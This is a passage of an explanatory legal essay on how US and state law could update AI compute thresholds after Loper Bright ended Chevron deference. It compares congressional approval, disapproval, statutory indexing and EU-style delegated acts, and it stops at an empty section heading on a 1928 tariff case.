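# Delegating technical threshold updates to agencies after the end of Chevron deference

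## Compute thresholds, efficiency indexes and what Loper Bright decided

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to the developer of an AI model. Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a decision rule that compares a measurable quantity, such as training compute, with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more regulatory scrutiny. In most American texts the value is 10^26 operations.

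That number goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train more efficiently, so a capability that took 10^26 operations one year takes fewer the next. If the legal number stays fixed, developers can eventually build the models that worried the drafters without crossing it. Somebody has to change the number, and an efficiency index is one way to work out by how much. Such an index is an official, regularly published measure of how much less computation developers need over time to reach the same AI capability.

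It is harder to say who may lawfully make the change, and US law on that question shifted on June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference. Under that practice, federal courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

### The number in current law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one of 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have since adopted its figure. California was first, with *California SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and again, as amended, in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027. Illinois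 became the third state on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

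These are state laws, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them, does not apply to the state offices that administer them. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision rests on the APA, so it does not govern how a California court treats a California agency. The states are still a useful comparison because their legislatures have already had to decide how to handle a threshold that becomes outdated. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of "frontier model" every year and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update it. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act must include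 any recommended updates in an annual report from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as one chamber passed it), contains a similar reporting duty from 2029.

Congress has enacted no counterpart, leaving what Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described as a state-led approach. The nearest thing to a federal threshold is in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's threshold also starts at 10^26 operations. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

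Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but developers are also using far more computation on their largest models, which can be a reason to raise it. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislator who wants the law to cover only the few most advanced models will therefore want to raise the threshold over time, while one who wants it to cover every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability will want to lower it. An efficiency index serves the second aim but does little for the first. California's instruction to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" is closer to the first.

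### From an index to a new threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The paper concludes that regulators must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. It adds that such training could eventually fit on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, perhaps on a single consumer graphics processor, and that governing AI through compute would then probably stop working. Updating the threshold would postpone this outcome but not prevent it.

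An index can express its result as a halving time, the number of months in which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by half. The updated threshold is then

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

where T0 is the starting threshold, t is the number of months since the start, and h is the halving time in months. The fraction t/h counts how many halvings have fitted into the elapsed time.

If T0 = 10^26 and, purely for illustration, h = 8 months, the threshold halves three times in 24 months and falls to 1.25 × 10^25, close to the one the European Union uses now. If h = 6 months, it halves four times in the same period and falls to 6.25 × 10^24. A two-month disagreement about the halving time therefore changes the threshold by a factor of two within two years, and the ratio between the two thresholds keeps growing.

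Some researchers give an annual factor instead of a halving time. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the halving time in months is h = 12 / log2(r), so a factor of 3 corresponds to about 7.6 months. The halving time can also change. Suppose an index showed a halving time of 8 months in the first year and 12 months in the second. The threshold would fall to about 3.5 × 10^25 after the first year and about 1.8 × 10^25 after the second. If the law fixed h at 8 months, the threshold would instead be 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, which is lower than the measured progress would justify.

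The multiplication is simple, but someone must first choose the starting number T0, the capability to hold fixed, the tests that show when a model has reached it, and how often the legal number changes. Choosing T0 is a judgment about which models are risky enough to regulate. Measuring h depends on the choice of capability and tests, even though it looks like a finding of fact. Much of the legal argument is about which of these choices Congress must make itself and which it can leave to others.

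An index of training efficiency would also miss a good deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around a training threshold. Developers can get more out of a model by using computation when it answers rather than during training, or they can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one (distillation). The paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Her criticism supports changing the number more often, and it equally supports giving whoever changes it some room for judgment, which a bare formula does not provide.

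### Statutes, regulations and judicial review

A statute is a law that Congress enacts. A regulation, or rule, is a binding text that a government agency issues. A federal agency has no lawmaking power except what Congress gives it by statute, and lawyers call this grant of power delegation. If Congress wrote a compute threshold of 10^26 into a statute and made no provision for changing it, an agency that preferred 10^25 could publish studies, testify and ask for an amendment, but it could not enforce its own number.

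An agency with rulemaking power must normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of the APA. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require this procedure for every regulation under it, including a change to the compute threshold.

A company burdened by a rule can then challenge it in federal court. Section 706 of the APA sets the standards for this judicial review. The court may "set aside" an unlawful rule, which removes its legal force. Lawyers call this vacatur. A developer facing a new threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 might argue that Congress never let the agency change the number, or it might accept that the agency had that power and argue that the agency got the halving time wrong. Section 706 treats these complaints very differently because the first concerns the meaning of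 a statute, which was the subject of the Chevron dispute, while the second concerns the agency's handling of evidence.

### What courts did under Chevron

Chevron deference takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the polluting equipment within one industrial grouping as a single source. The Supreme Court used a two-step analysis to decide whether the statute's wording allowed this.

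At step one of the *Chevron* test, a court used the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court applied what Congress had decided. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to step two and upheld the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The test typically applied where Congress had given the agency general authority to make rules with the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. It rested on the presumption that an ambiguity in such a statute was an implicit grant of power to the agency.

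Suppose Congress had imposed duties on developers of models that use "a very large quantity of computing power", and an agency read this to mean more than 10^26 operations. Two years later, citing better training methods, the agency read the same words to mean more than 1.25 × 10^25. Under Chevron, both readings would have had a fair chance of being upheld. The phrase does not specify a number, so a court would have reached step two, where an agency could still receive deference after changing its interpretation, as the Environmental Protection Agency had done more than once in the original case. Vague wording thus gave agencies a way to update a legal standard without further action by Congress.

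Chevron deference would have made little difference to compute thresholds fixed in statute. If a statute contains the figure 10^26, as the FRONTIER Act would, Congress has directly addressed the question, and a court would have stopped at Chevron's first step. An agency could not have read that figure as 10^25 while Chevron was in force, and it cannot do so now. The end of deference affects statutes with loose wording.

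### What the Court held in Loper Bright

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court decision that ended Chevron, arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service rule requiring operators of Atlantic herring boats to pay for the monitors who travel on board. The operators argued that the statute gave the agency no such power. Two courts of appeals upheld the rule, and the Supreme Court took up the cases only to decide whether to keep Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six Justices that Chevron was incompatible with the APA. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor and, in one of the two cases, by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson.

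The argument rests mainly on the text of section 706, which says the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law" and interpret statutory provisions. Congress attached no deferential standard to those words, but it did set deferential standards for policy and fact in the same section. A court may overturn an agency's policy choices if they are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", and its findings of fact in formal proceedings if they lack substantial evidence. Roberts reasoned that Congress knew how to tell judges to defer and did not do so for questions of law. Judges must therefore exercise independent judgment about what a statute means, and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous.

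The majority also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. Roberts wrote that ambiguity often arises because Congress did not foresee a question or could not settle it, and that neither shows such an intent. He held that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges find with the usual tools of interpretation, and that any other reading is "not permissible."

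The government had defended deference partly on grounds of expertise, and an agency might know much more than a judge about training runs. The Court answered that Congress does not necessarily take the power of interpretation away from the courts when an ambiguity involves a technical matter. Judges regularly decide technical cases with information from the parties and the agency. On this reasoning, the difficulty of measuring algorithmic progress does not entitle an agency to deference about what a compute statute means, and the agency has to find its authority in the statute.

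An agency's views still carry some weight. The Court reaffirmed *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision under which judges may look to an agency's interpretation for guidance. How much it counts depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been over time. A judge who isn't persuaded is free to disagree. An interpretation may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, which would help an agency that could show a court how training efficiency had changed. But the consistency factor would hurt the agency if it gave the same phrase a new numerical meaning every year, because courts give the least respect to interpretations that keep changing.

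Loper Bright also makes it harder for agencies to update thresholds by reinterpretation, because the majority repeated an earlier holding that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. A fixed meaning can still cover new facts. For example, a duty on models that "pose a catastrophic risk" would apply to different models in 2026 and in 2030. But if the best reading of a phrase is 10^26 operations, better algorithms do not change that reading to 10^25. The agency in the earlier example, which changed its number by rereading "a very large quantity", could now do so only if it persuaded a court that Congress had left the choice of number to the agency.

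### The passage on delegation

Congress can leave such choices to agencies, and the Court preserved that power in Loper Bright. The passage that does so, at 603 U.S. 394–396, is the most important part of the opinion for compute thresholds. The Court observed there that the best reading of a statute may be that the agency has "a degree of discretion", and that Congress has often passed such statutes. When a court respects an agency's choice under one of them, it has read the statute for itself and concluded that Congress gave the choice to the agency, which is different from Chevron deference.

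Roberts gave examples of the wording that has this effect. The clearest is an express delegation, in which Congress authorizes an agency to give meaning to a particular statutory term. A footnote quotes two such delegations. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services", as the Secretary of Labor defines those terms by regulation. A nuclear safety statute requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. A compute statute could likewise define a frontier model as one whose training used more operations than the Secretary of Commerce specifies by regulation. The agency could then set the number without anyone first having to find an ambiguity in the statute.

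Congress can also empower an agency to make rules that "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825). A general power to issue regulations carrying out an AI statute might fit that description. It would plausibly let the agency decide how developers should count operations when they train a model in several stages, or what records they must keep. It is a much weaker basis for changing a threshold set in the statute, because Congress has already supplied that detail.

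The remaining examples are words that leave an agency with flexibility, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The footnote cites a Clean Air Act provision under which the Environmental Protection Agency regulates power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". Congress could similarly tell an agency to set the compute threshold at an appropriate level. This wording is less secure than an express power to define, because a court must first decide whether the flexible word applies to the number itself or to something else in the statute, and then how far the flexibility extends.

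The FRONTIER Act does not exactly match any of the Court's footnoted examples, which are statutes that authorize an agency to define a term. The Act would set a number in the statute and authorize an official to increase it by regulation. The difference probably matters little, since the Court introduced its list as examples and an explicit power to reset a number leaves no doubt that Congress meant to delegate.

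"A very large quantity of computing power" might be an ambiguity, in which case the judge finds the best meaning, or a deliberate grant of flexibility, in which case the agency chooses. The wording is the same either way, and after Loper Bright a court decides which it is without deferring to the agency. The Congressional Research Service expected that courts might respond to the loss of Chevron by finding more readily that statutes delegate authority, and that Congress might respond by delegating more expressly. It treated both as open questions at the end of 2024, and lower courts have been working through the first since then. When Congress writes a new statute, it is safer to make the delegation explicit.

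Once a court concludes that Congress has delegated discretion, the Supreme Court left it three tasks:

1. Recognize the delegation, provided that it is constitutional. The proviso refers to the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not hand its legislative power to others.

2. Fix the boundaries of the delegated authority. The judge does this independently, because how far a power extends is a question of law. Under the FRONTIER Act a regulation that lowered the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25 would fall outside the boundary, however good the index behind it, because the official could only increase the number. The bill does list advances in algorithmic efficiency among the things the official must take into account, but that list guides the use of the power and would not enlarge it.

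3. Check that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within those boundaries. This is arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which the court asks whether the agency's factual and policy choices were reasoned and had support in the record. The judge does not pick the halving time. The agency does, and it must be able to explain how it got there.

The agency can only try to persuade courts about whether it has a power and how far that power extends. Courts still review its choices within that power deferentially, as the Congressional Research Service stressed, because Chevron never governed policy discretion.

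Who may change a compute threshold, and on what authority, depends on the statute Congress writes. Congress has four main options. It could vote on each new number before it takes effect. It could put the update formula in the statute, so that the threshold moves with the index without any further decision by an official. It could expressly delegate the number to an agency, which would reset it through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Or it could give that power to an independent body like the Federal Reserve, whose members the President could not remove at will.

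## The case for requiring Congress to approve each new number

The main reason to make Congress vote on a compute threshold is that it decides which companies have legal duties, and those duties can be heavy. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require a developer above the threshold to give the Department of Energy its model's code, training data and weights (the learned parameters) on request. The developer could not release the model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. If agency officials halved the threshold, these duties would apply to companies that had none before, and voters could not remove those officials.

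Whether the threshold should fall with the cost of a capability or rise with the largest models depends on the purpose of the law, which an efficiency index can't settle. Members of Congress decide such questions in recorded votes and can lose their seats over them. In *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026), Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, argues more generally that agencies should send their actions to Congress so that elected officials answer for them.

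A number that Congress enacts is also much safer in court. A developer cannot argue that an agency exceeded its authority if the number is in a statute. It also cannot challenge the number for relying on the wrong halving time, because arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to agencies and not to Congress. The number raises no nondelegation problem, even under Justice Neil Gorsuch's view that Congress must make the main policy choices itself. Developers could still bring constitutional claims, for example under the First Amendment, or dispute how to count the operations in a particular training run.

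### What S. 2938 would do

The bill initially sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under section 3(1)(B), the Secretary of Energy may propose a replacement definition by rule, but it takes effect only after the Secretary submits it to Congress and a joint resolution approving it becomes law. The Secretary could propose a higher number, a lower one, or a definition that doesn't use compute at all. The clause contains no criteria, schedule, or index.

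Congress would still get regular evidence. The Secretary would have to send it a plan for federal oversight within 360 days and update the plan every year, including strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, praised the plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for creating an impetus for Congress to act. But the bill would not require Congress to vote.

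The approval clause adds little legally, because Congress can already amend a definition it has enacted and a Secretary can recommend an amendment. The clause does add a formal rule, which would normally go through notice and comment first, so a new threshold would need both a rulemaking and an act of Congress. The bill gives the approving resolution no special procedure, so committees could ignore it and a Senate minority could block it.

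The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee when it was introduced on September 29, 2025, and Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2938* still lists that referral as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee there, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition might still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will die and have to be reintroduced.

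### Why one chamber cannot hold a veto

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a statute cannot let the House or the Senate alone block a new number, although that would be quicker than requiring Congress to approve each one. Congress had written that kind of clause, called a legislative veto, into many statutes in the twentieth century before the Court ended the practice.

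Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials suspended his deportation. The statute allowed either chamber of Congress alone to cancel a suspension, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others. The Senate did not vote, and the President had no chance to sign or veto the decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that the House had legislated, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Under Article I, Congress can do that only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President. Within weeks the Court applied the ruling to vetoes that required votes of both chambers but were not presented to the President.

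A new compute threshold changes the legal duties of developers, so the same reasoning applies to it. S. 2938 complies because its joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President. It would not comply if the Secretary's number stood unless the House objected.

An opponent could point out that an approval requirement brings back the one-chamber veto in practice, since either chamber can block a new number by declining to vote. This is not a constitutional defect, because a number that the Secretary has only proposed has no legal force, and a chamber that ignores it leaves everyone's rights unchanged. In Chadha, by contrast, the House took away a suspension of deportation that Chadha had already received. Declining to vote on a proposed number is like ignoring a bill from the other chamber.

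### Four designs, compared by what happens if Congress does nothing

A legislature can take part in an update in at least four ways that satisfy *Chadha* or, in California, the equivalent state rules. They differ most in what happens when the legislature does not act.

| Design | Examples | If the legislature does nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | S. 2938, the REINS Act proposal | The old number stays | A joint resolution that becomes law |
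| Disapproval allowed | Congressional Review Act | The new number takes effect | A joint resolution that becomes law |
| Package that stands unless rejected | Military base closures, sentencing guidelines | The package takes effect | A joint resolution or other act that becomes law |
| Advice only | California's SB 53 | The old number stays | An ordinary state statute |

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would require Congress to approve every major rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A rule would lapse if Congress didn't approve it within 70 legislative or session days, with a temporary exception for emergencies. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

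The REINS text also removes much of the legal protection that congressional approval could give a threshold. Under that text, approval does not cure any legal defect in the rule, so a developer could still sue over a threshold that both chambers had endorsed. S. 2938 has no such clause, and the Supreme Court has long let Congress ratify an agency's action after the fact, so a court would probably treat approval under S. 2938 as settling whether the agency had authority to set the threshold. Congress could remove the doubt by putting the number itself in the joint resolution.

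The federal government has little experience with requiring Congress to approve agency action. After *Chadha*, Congress allowed presidents to reorganize executive agencies only if it approved the plan by joint resolution. That power lasted less than two months in late 1984, and President Reagan submitted no plan under it.

Congress could already use the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to disapprove a compute threshold that an agency reset by rule. The act covers nearly all agency rules, including those of independent commissions. The agency must send the rule to Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Congress then has 60 days, not counting long recesses, to use special procedures for a joint resolution of disapproval.

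GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 rules that Congress had overturned under the Act by April 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules* counts 90,481 rules in GAO's records through January 2025, or about one disapproval for every 2,100 rules. President Trump signed most of the disapprovals, with 16 in his first term and 23 so far in his second, while President George W. Bush signed one and President Biden three. Presidents have vetoed another 17 disapprovals, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

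The bursts occur because the president's signature is needed. Presidents rarely sign the repeal of a rule their own administration issued, and the American Action Forum adds that the opposing party must usually control all of Congress. The Act therefore works mostly against a departing president's last rules. An agency that lowered the threshold in a president's final months would run a real risk of repeal, but one that did so in the second year would be fairly safe.

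One of the 43 rules resembles a compute threshold. Congress had authorized the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to supervise the "larger participants" in certain financial markets and to define that term by rule. In December 2024 the Bureau set the threshold for digital payment apps at 50 million transactions a year. A new majority in Congress overturned the rule in May 2025, even though the Bureau had express authority to decide who was covered.

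Disapproval could also be awkward for a number meant to change often, because the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress later authorizes it. If Congress rejected a threshold of 1.25 × 10^25, the agency could not readopt it on its own, but it is much less clear whether 6.25 × 10^24, calculated by the same method a year later, would count as substantially the same rule. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission did adopt a revised rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments, three years after Congress rejected an earlier one.

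The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is now considering how far the bar extends. Congress rejected a broad Federal Communications Commission privacy rule in 2017, and industry groups argue that this also blocks a later rule on data breaches because one part of the rejected rule covered the same subject (*Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). The full court has agreed to rehear the case (Guillén, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*, August 2026). If the industry groups win, an agency would have good reason to issue each new threshold as a separate, short rule, so that Congress could not reject it along with other provisions.

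Closing military bases was nearly impossible while each member of Congress could defend the base at home. Starting in 1988, Congress gave the job to a series of commissions. Under the 1990 version of the procedure, the President had to accept or return the commission's whole list, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it by joint resolution within 45 days. All five rounds between 1988 and 2005 took effect. In 2005 the House defeated a resolution of disapproval by 324 to 85.

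The all-or-nothing vote on base closures kept members of Congress from trading votes to protect their own districts. Compute thresholds mostly don't have that problem, because one number applies to the whole country and leaves members nothing to trade. The timing rule for base closures is easier to borrow. But Congress has to authorize each round of closures, and it has authorized none since the 2005 round, despite several requests from the Defense Department.

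The federal sentencing guidelines are a closer match, because an expert commission revises them repeatedly and much of their content is numerical. The US Sentencing Commission may send amendments to Congress by May 1 each year, and they normally take effect on November 1 unless Congress passes a law to stop or change them. The commission has made more than 800 numbered amendments since the first guidelines in 1987. Congress has blocked two, both in 1995. One would have ended the practice of punishing crack offenses much more heavily than powder cocaine offenses, and the other concerned money laundering. On this record, Congress leaves technical revisions alone and intervenes when an amendment becomes politically important. The process can also stall at the commission, which had no quorum from 2019 to 2022 and could not send any amendments.

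The annual reassessment in California's SB 53 will produce only a recommendation, and the legislature will not have to vote on it. The process does not start until 2027, so it has no record yet. S. 2938 is close to the California design in practice, because Congress would not have to vote on a Secretary's proposal either.

### The European Union's middle course

The European Union gives its legislature a kind of control that *Chadha* rules out in the United States. Under article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, amends the compute threshold itself through a delegated act, a binding measure that updates limited parts of a law. The article expressly mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* contrasts this with SB 53's bare duty to reassess.

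The Commission must notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, of each new number. The number takes effect unless either objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to set new numbers.

An objection by the Parliament alone is much like the House vote in *Chadha*. The European arrangement updates the number by default but still lets either half of the legislature block the change. Congress cannot have both features. It can require approval, which gives each chamber control but stops every update that Congress neglects, or it can rely on disapproval, which lets updates take effect by default but usually requires the President's signature to block one. Justice Byron White complained of roughly this dilemma in his *Chadha* dissent.

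### Whether fast procedures can force a vote

The main objection to requiring approval is that an obsolete number would stay in force whenever Congress failed to act, as it often does. From January through July 2026, Congress enacted 34 public laws on all subjects (Congressional Record, *Data on Legislative Activity*, 2026). In September, after a series of public warnings from AI company employees, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill on AI "kill switches" (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Later that month, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). If the compute needed for a given capability halves roughly every eight months, two years without an update would leave a threshold meant to track capability eight times too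 high.

If Congress leaves a threshold unchanged as more models cross it, the threshold becomes what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Those developers have money and a clear reason to ask Congress for a higher number. Developers of dangerous models that fall below the threshold will not ask to be regulated. If Congress must approve each new number, it will therefore probably respond more to pressure to raise the threshold than to pressure to lower it.

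Supporters of approval can answer that Congress has ways to make itself vote. A statute can have a resolution introduced automatically, remove it from committee control after a set number of days, bar amendments, and limit debate to a few hours. Trade agreements are the best evidence that this works. Since 1974 Congress has approved more than a dozen under such rules, and each needed an affirmative vote in both chambers.

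The Congressional Review Act shows how much the Senate's 60-vote hurdle matters. In 2026 Congress used the Act to overturn a ban on new mining near the Boundary Waters wilderness in Minnesota. The Senate vote was 50 to 49, according to LegiList, ten short of the 60 votes usually needed. CongressDocket shows that the resolution took 15 weeks from introduction to signature. A resolution approving a new threshold might be easier to get signed, since the President's own Secretary would have proposed the number.

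But the Act's fast track lets Congress vote quickly without requiring it to vote. In June 2026 the Senate let another disapproval resolution lapse, this one on a plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument in Utah (Owens, *Tribes, Enviro Groups Hail Setback To Utah Monument Fight*, 2026). The fast track also does not cover initial consideration in the House (Congressional Research Service, *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, 2018). A new statute could set a firm deadline in both chambers, as the trade laws do, but the Constitution lets each chamber change its own rules. When President Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 to remove the deadline, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

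Fast-track procedures can overcome a filibuster or a hostile committee, but not a majority that prefers to avoid the subject. If Congress votes down a new number, voters know whom to hold responsible, and supporters of the approval requirement can fairly say that the system worked. But if leaders never schedule a vote, the old number stays in force and no member has to defend it. S. 2938 as written makes it easy to avoid a vote, so its sponsors would need to add at least a deadline and a protected vote to support their democratic argument for the clause.

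Congress could instead let each new number take effect unless it passed a law against it, as it does for the sentencing guidelines. Inaction would then no longer block updates, but the numbers would lose their protection in court, because a number that takes effect without a vote is still the agency's. The Congressional Review Act applies the same principle to ordinary rules by barring courts from inferring anything about Congress's intent from its failure to disapprove one.

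## The case for putting the update formula in the statute

Congress could avoid both repeated votes and agency discretion by voting once on a formula. The statute would set the starting threshold, name the efficiency index and spell out the arithmetic. An agency would do the calculation each year and publish the result. Lawyers call this statutory indexing, and Congress already uses it for pensions, merger reviews and fines.

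When a formula in the statute lowers a threshold, the new number has most of the legal protection of one that Congress enacts, because the agency decides nothing. A developer could sue over a mistake in the calculation, but not over whether the threshold should have fallen. The formula also changes who has to lobby, because developers who benefit from an outdated threshold could no longer count on Congress to do nothing. They would have to persuade both chambers and the President to stop the update.

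Congress would still have to decide what the threshold is for. If it wanted to cover only the few largest models, the formula would need a different index, perhaps the average computation used in the ten largest recent training runs.

### How Congress indexes numbers today

Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Before that, Congress voted on each increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly price index for urban wage earners, the CPI-W. The Social Security Administration averages the index for July, August and September, compares that with the average for the same months a year earlier, and raises benefits by the percentage difference, rounded to a tenth of a point. In October 2026 the increase came to 3.6 percent, or about $75 a month for the average retiree, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6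 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

Congress tied other Social Security numbers to wages instead. The Social Security Administration announced on the same day that the maximum earnings subject to Social Security tax will rise from $184,500 to $192,300 in 2027. That is an increase of about 4.2 percent. Two indexes can produce different increases in the same year, and Congress chose which index applies to each number.

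Merger-notification thresholds are closer to a compute threshold, because they determine which companies must report to the government. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must first notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Congress set the main threshold at $50 million in 2000 and told the FTC to adjust it every year for changes in gross national product (GNP). The FTC divides the latest fiscal year's GNP by the figure for the year that ended in September 2003, then multiplies $50 million by the result. For 2026 the threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) shows. The new threshold applies to deals that close on or after February 17, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5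 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

A 2015 statute governs how agencies across the federal government update civil penalties. Each year, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies a multiplier based on the change in the consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U) from one October to the next. Each agency multiplies its current penalties by that number and rounds to the nearest dollar. The multiplier for 2025 was 1.02598, which raised a $13,946 penalty for false claims to $14,308 in an example from the Office of Management and Budget (2024).

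The FTC calculates each year's merger threshold from the original $50 million, while agencies calculate each year's penalty by multiplying the previous year's amount. An error in one year's merger threshold therefore disappears from the next calculation, but an error in a penalty stays in every later amount until someone corrects it. A compute threshold should work like the merger threshold, with each update calculated from the original figure.

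The penalty system broke down in 2026 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce the October 2025 CPI-U during the government shutdown of October and November. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) told agencies to keep their 2025 penalties. The statute specifies October data and provides no other method, so he concluded that OMB had no authority to use one and that trying would create serious litigation risks. The Labor Department then announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would make no adjustment that year.

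The same shutdown did not stop the 2026 Social Security increase. The Boston Globe's *Social Security recipients get a 2.8% cost-of-living boost in 2026* (2025) reported that the announcement came a week late, but the increase was still due in January as usual. The formula uses price data from July to September, and the shutdown began in October.

### Why the calculation needs no public comment

Agencies take public comments to inform their choices. When a statute fixes the starting number, the index and the arithmetic, a comment could point out a multiplication error but could not properly persuade the agency to depart from the formula. Requiring comments every year would delay each update by months and, apart from catching such errors, would not change the result.

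Congress can expressly exempt updates from the APA's rulemaking section, as it did in the penalty statute, under which agencies "shall make the adjustment notwithstanding section 553". Most of these adjustments also skip White House review, provided that they do nothing else and have an annual effect below $100 million. The FTC also publishes its merger thresholds without proposing them first, as an "annual notice of revision" in *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026).

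Where Congress has said nothing, section 553 lets an agency skip comments for good cause, including when they would be "unnecessary". The Labor Department relied on this exception in May 2026 to delete an overtime rule that two courts had already vacated. It explained in the Federal Register's *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (2026) that it was only restoring the earlier text and not exercising discretion. An agency that calculated a compute threshold from a statutory formula could make much the same argument, unless it also chose the tests behind the index.

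### The tariff case of 1928

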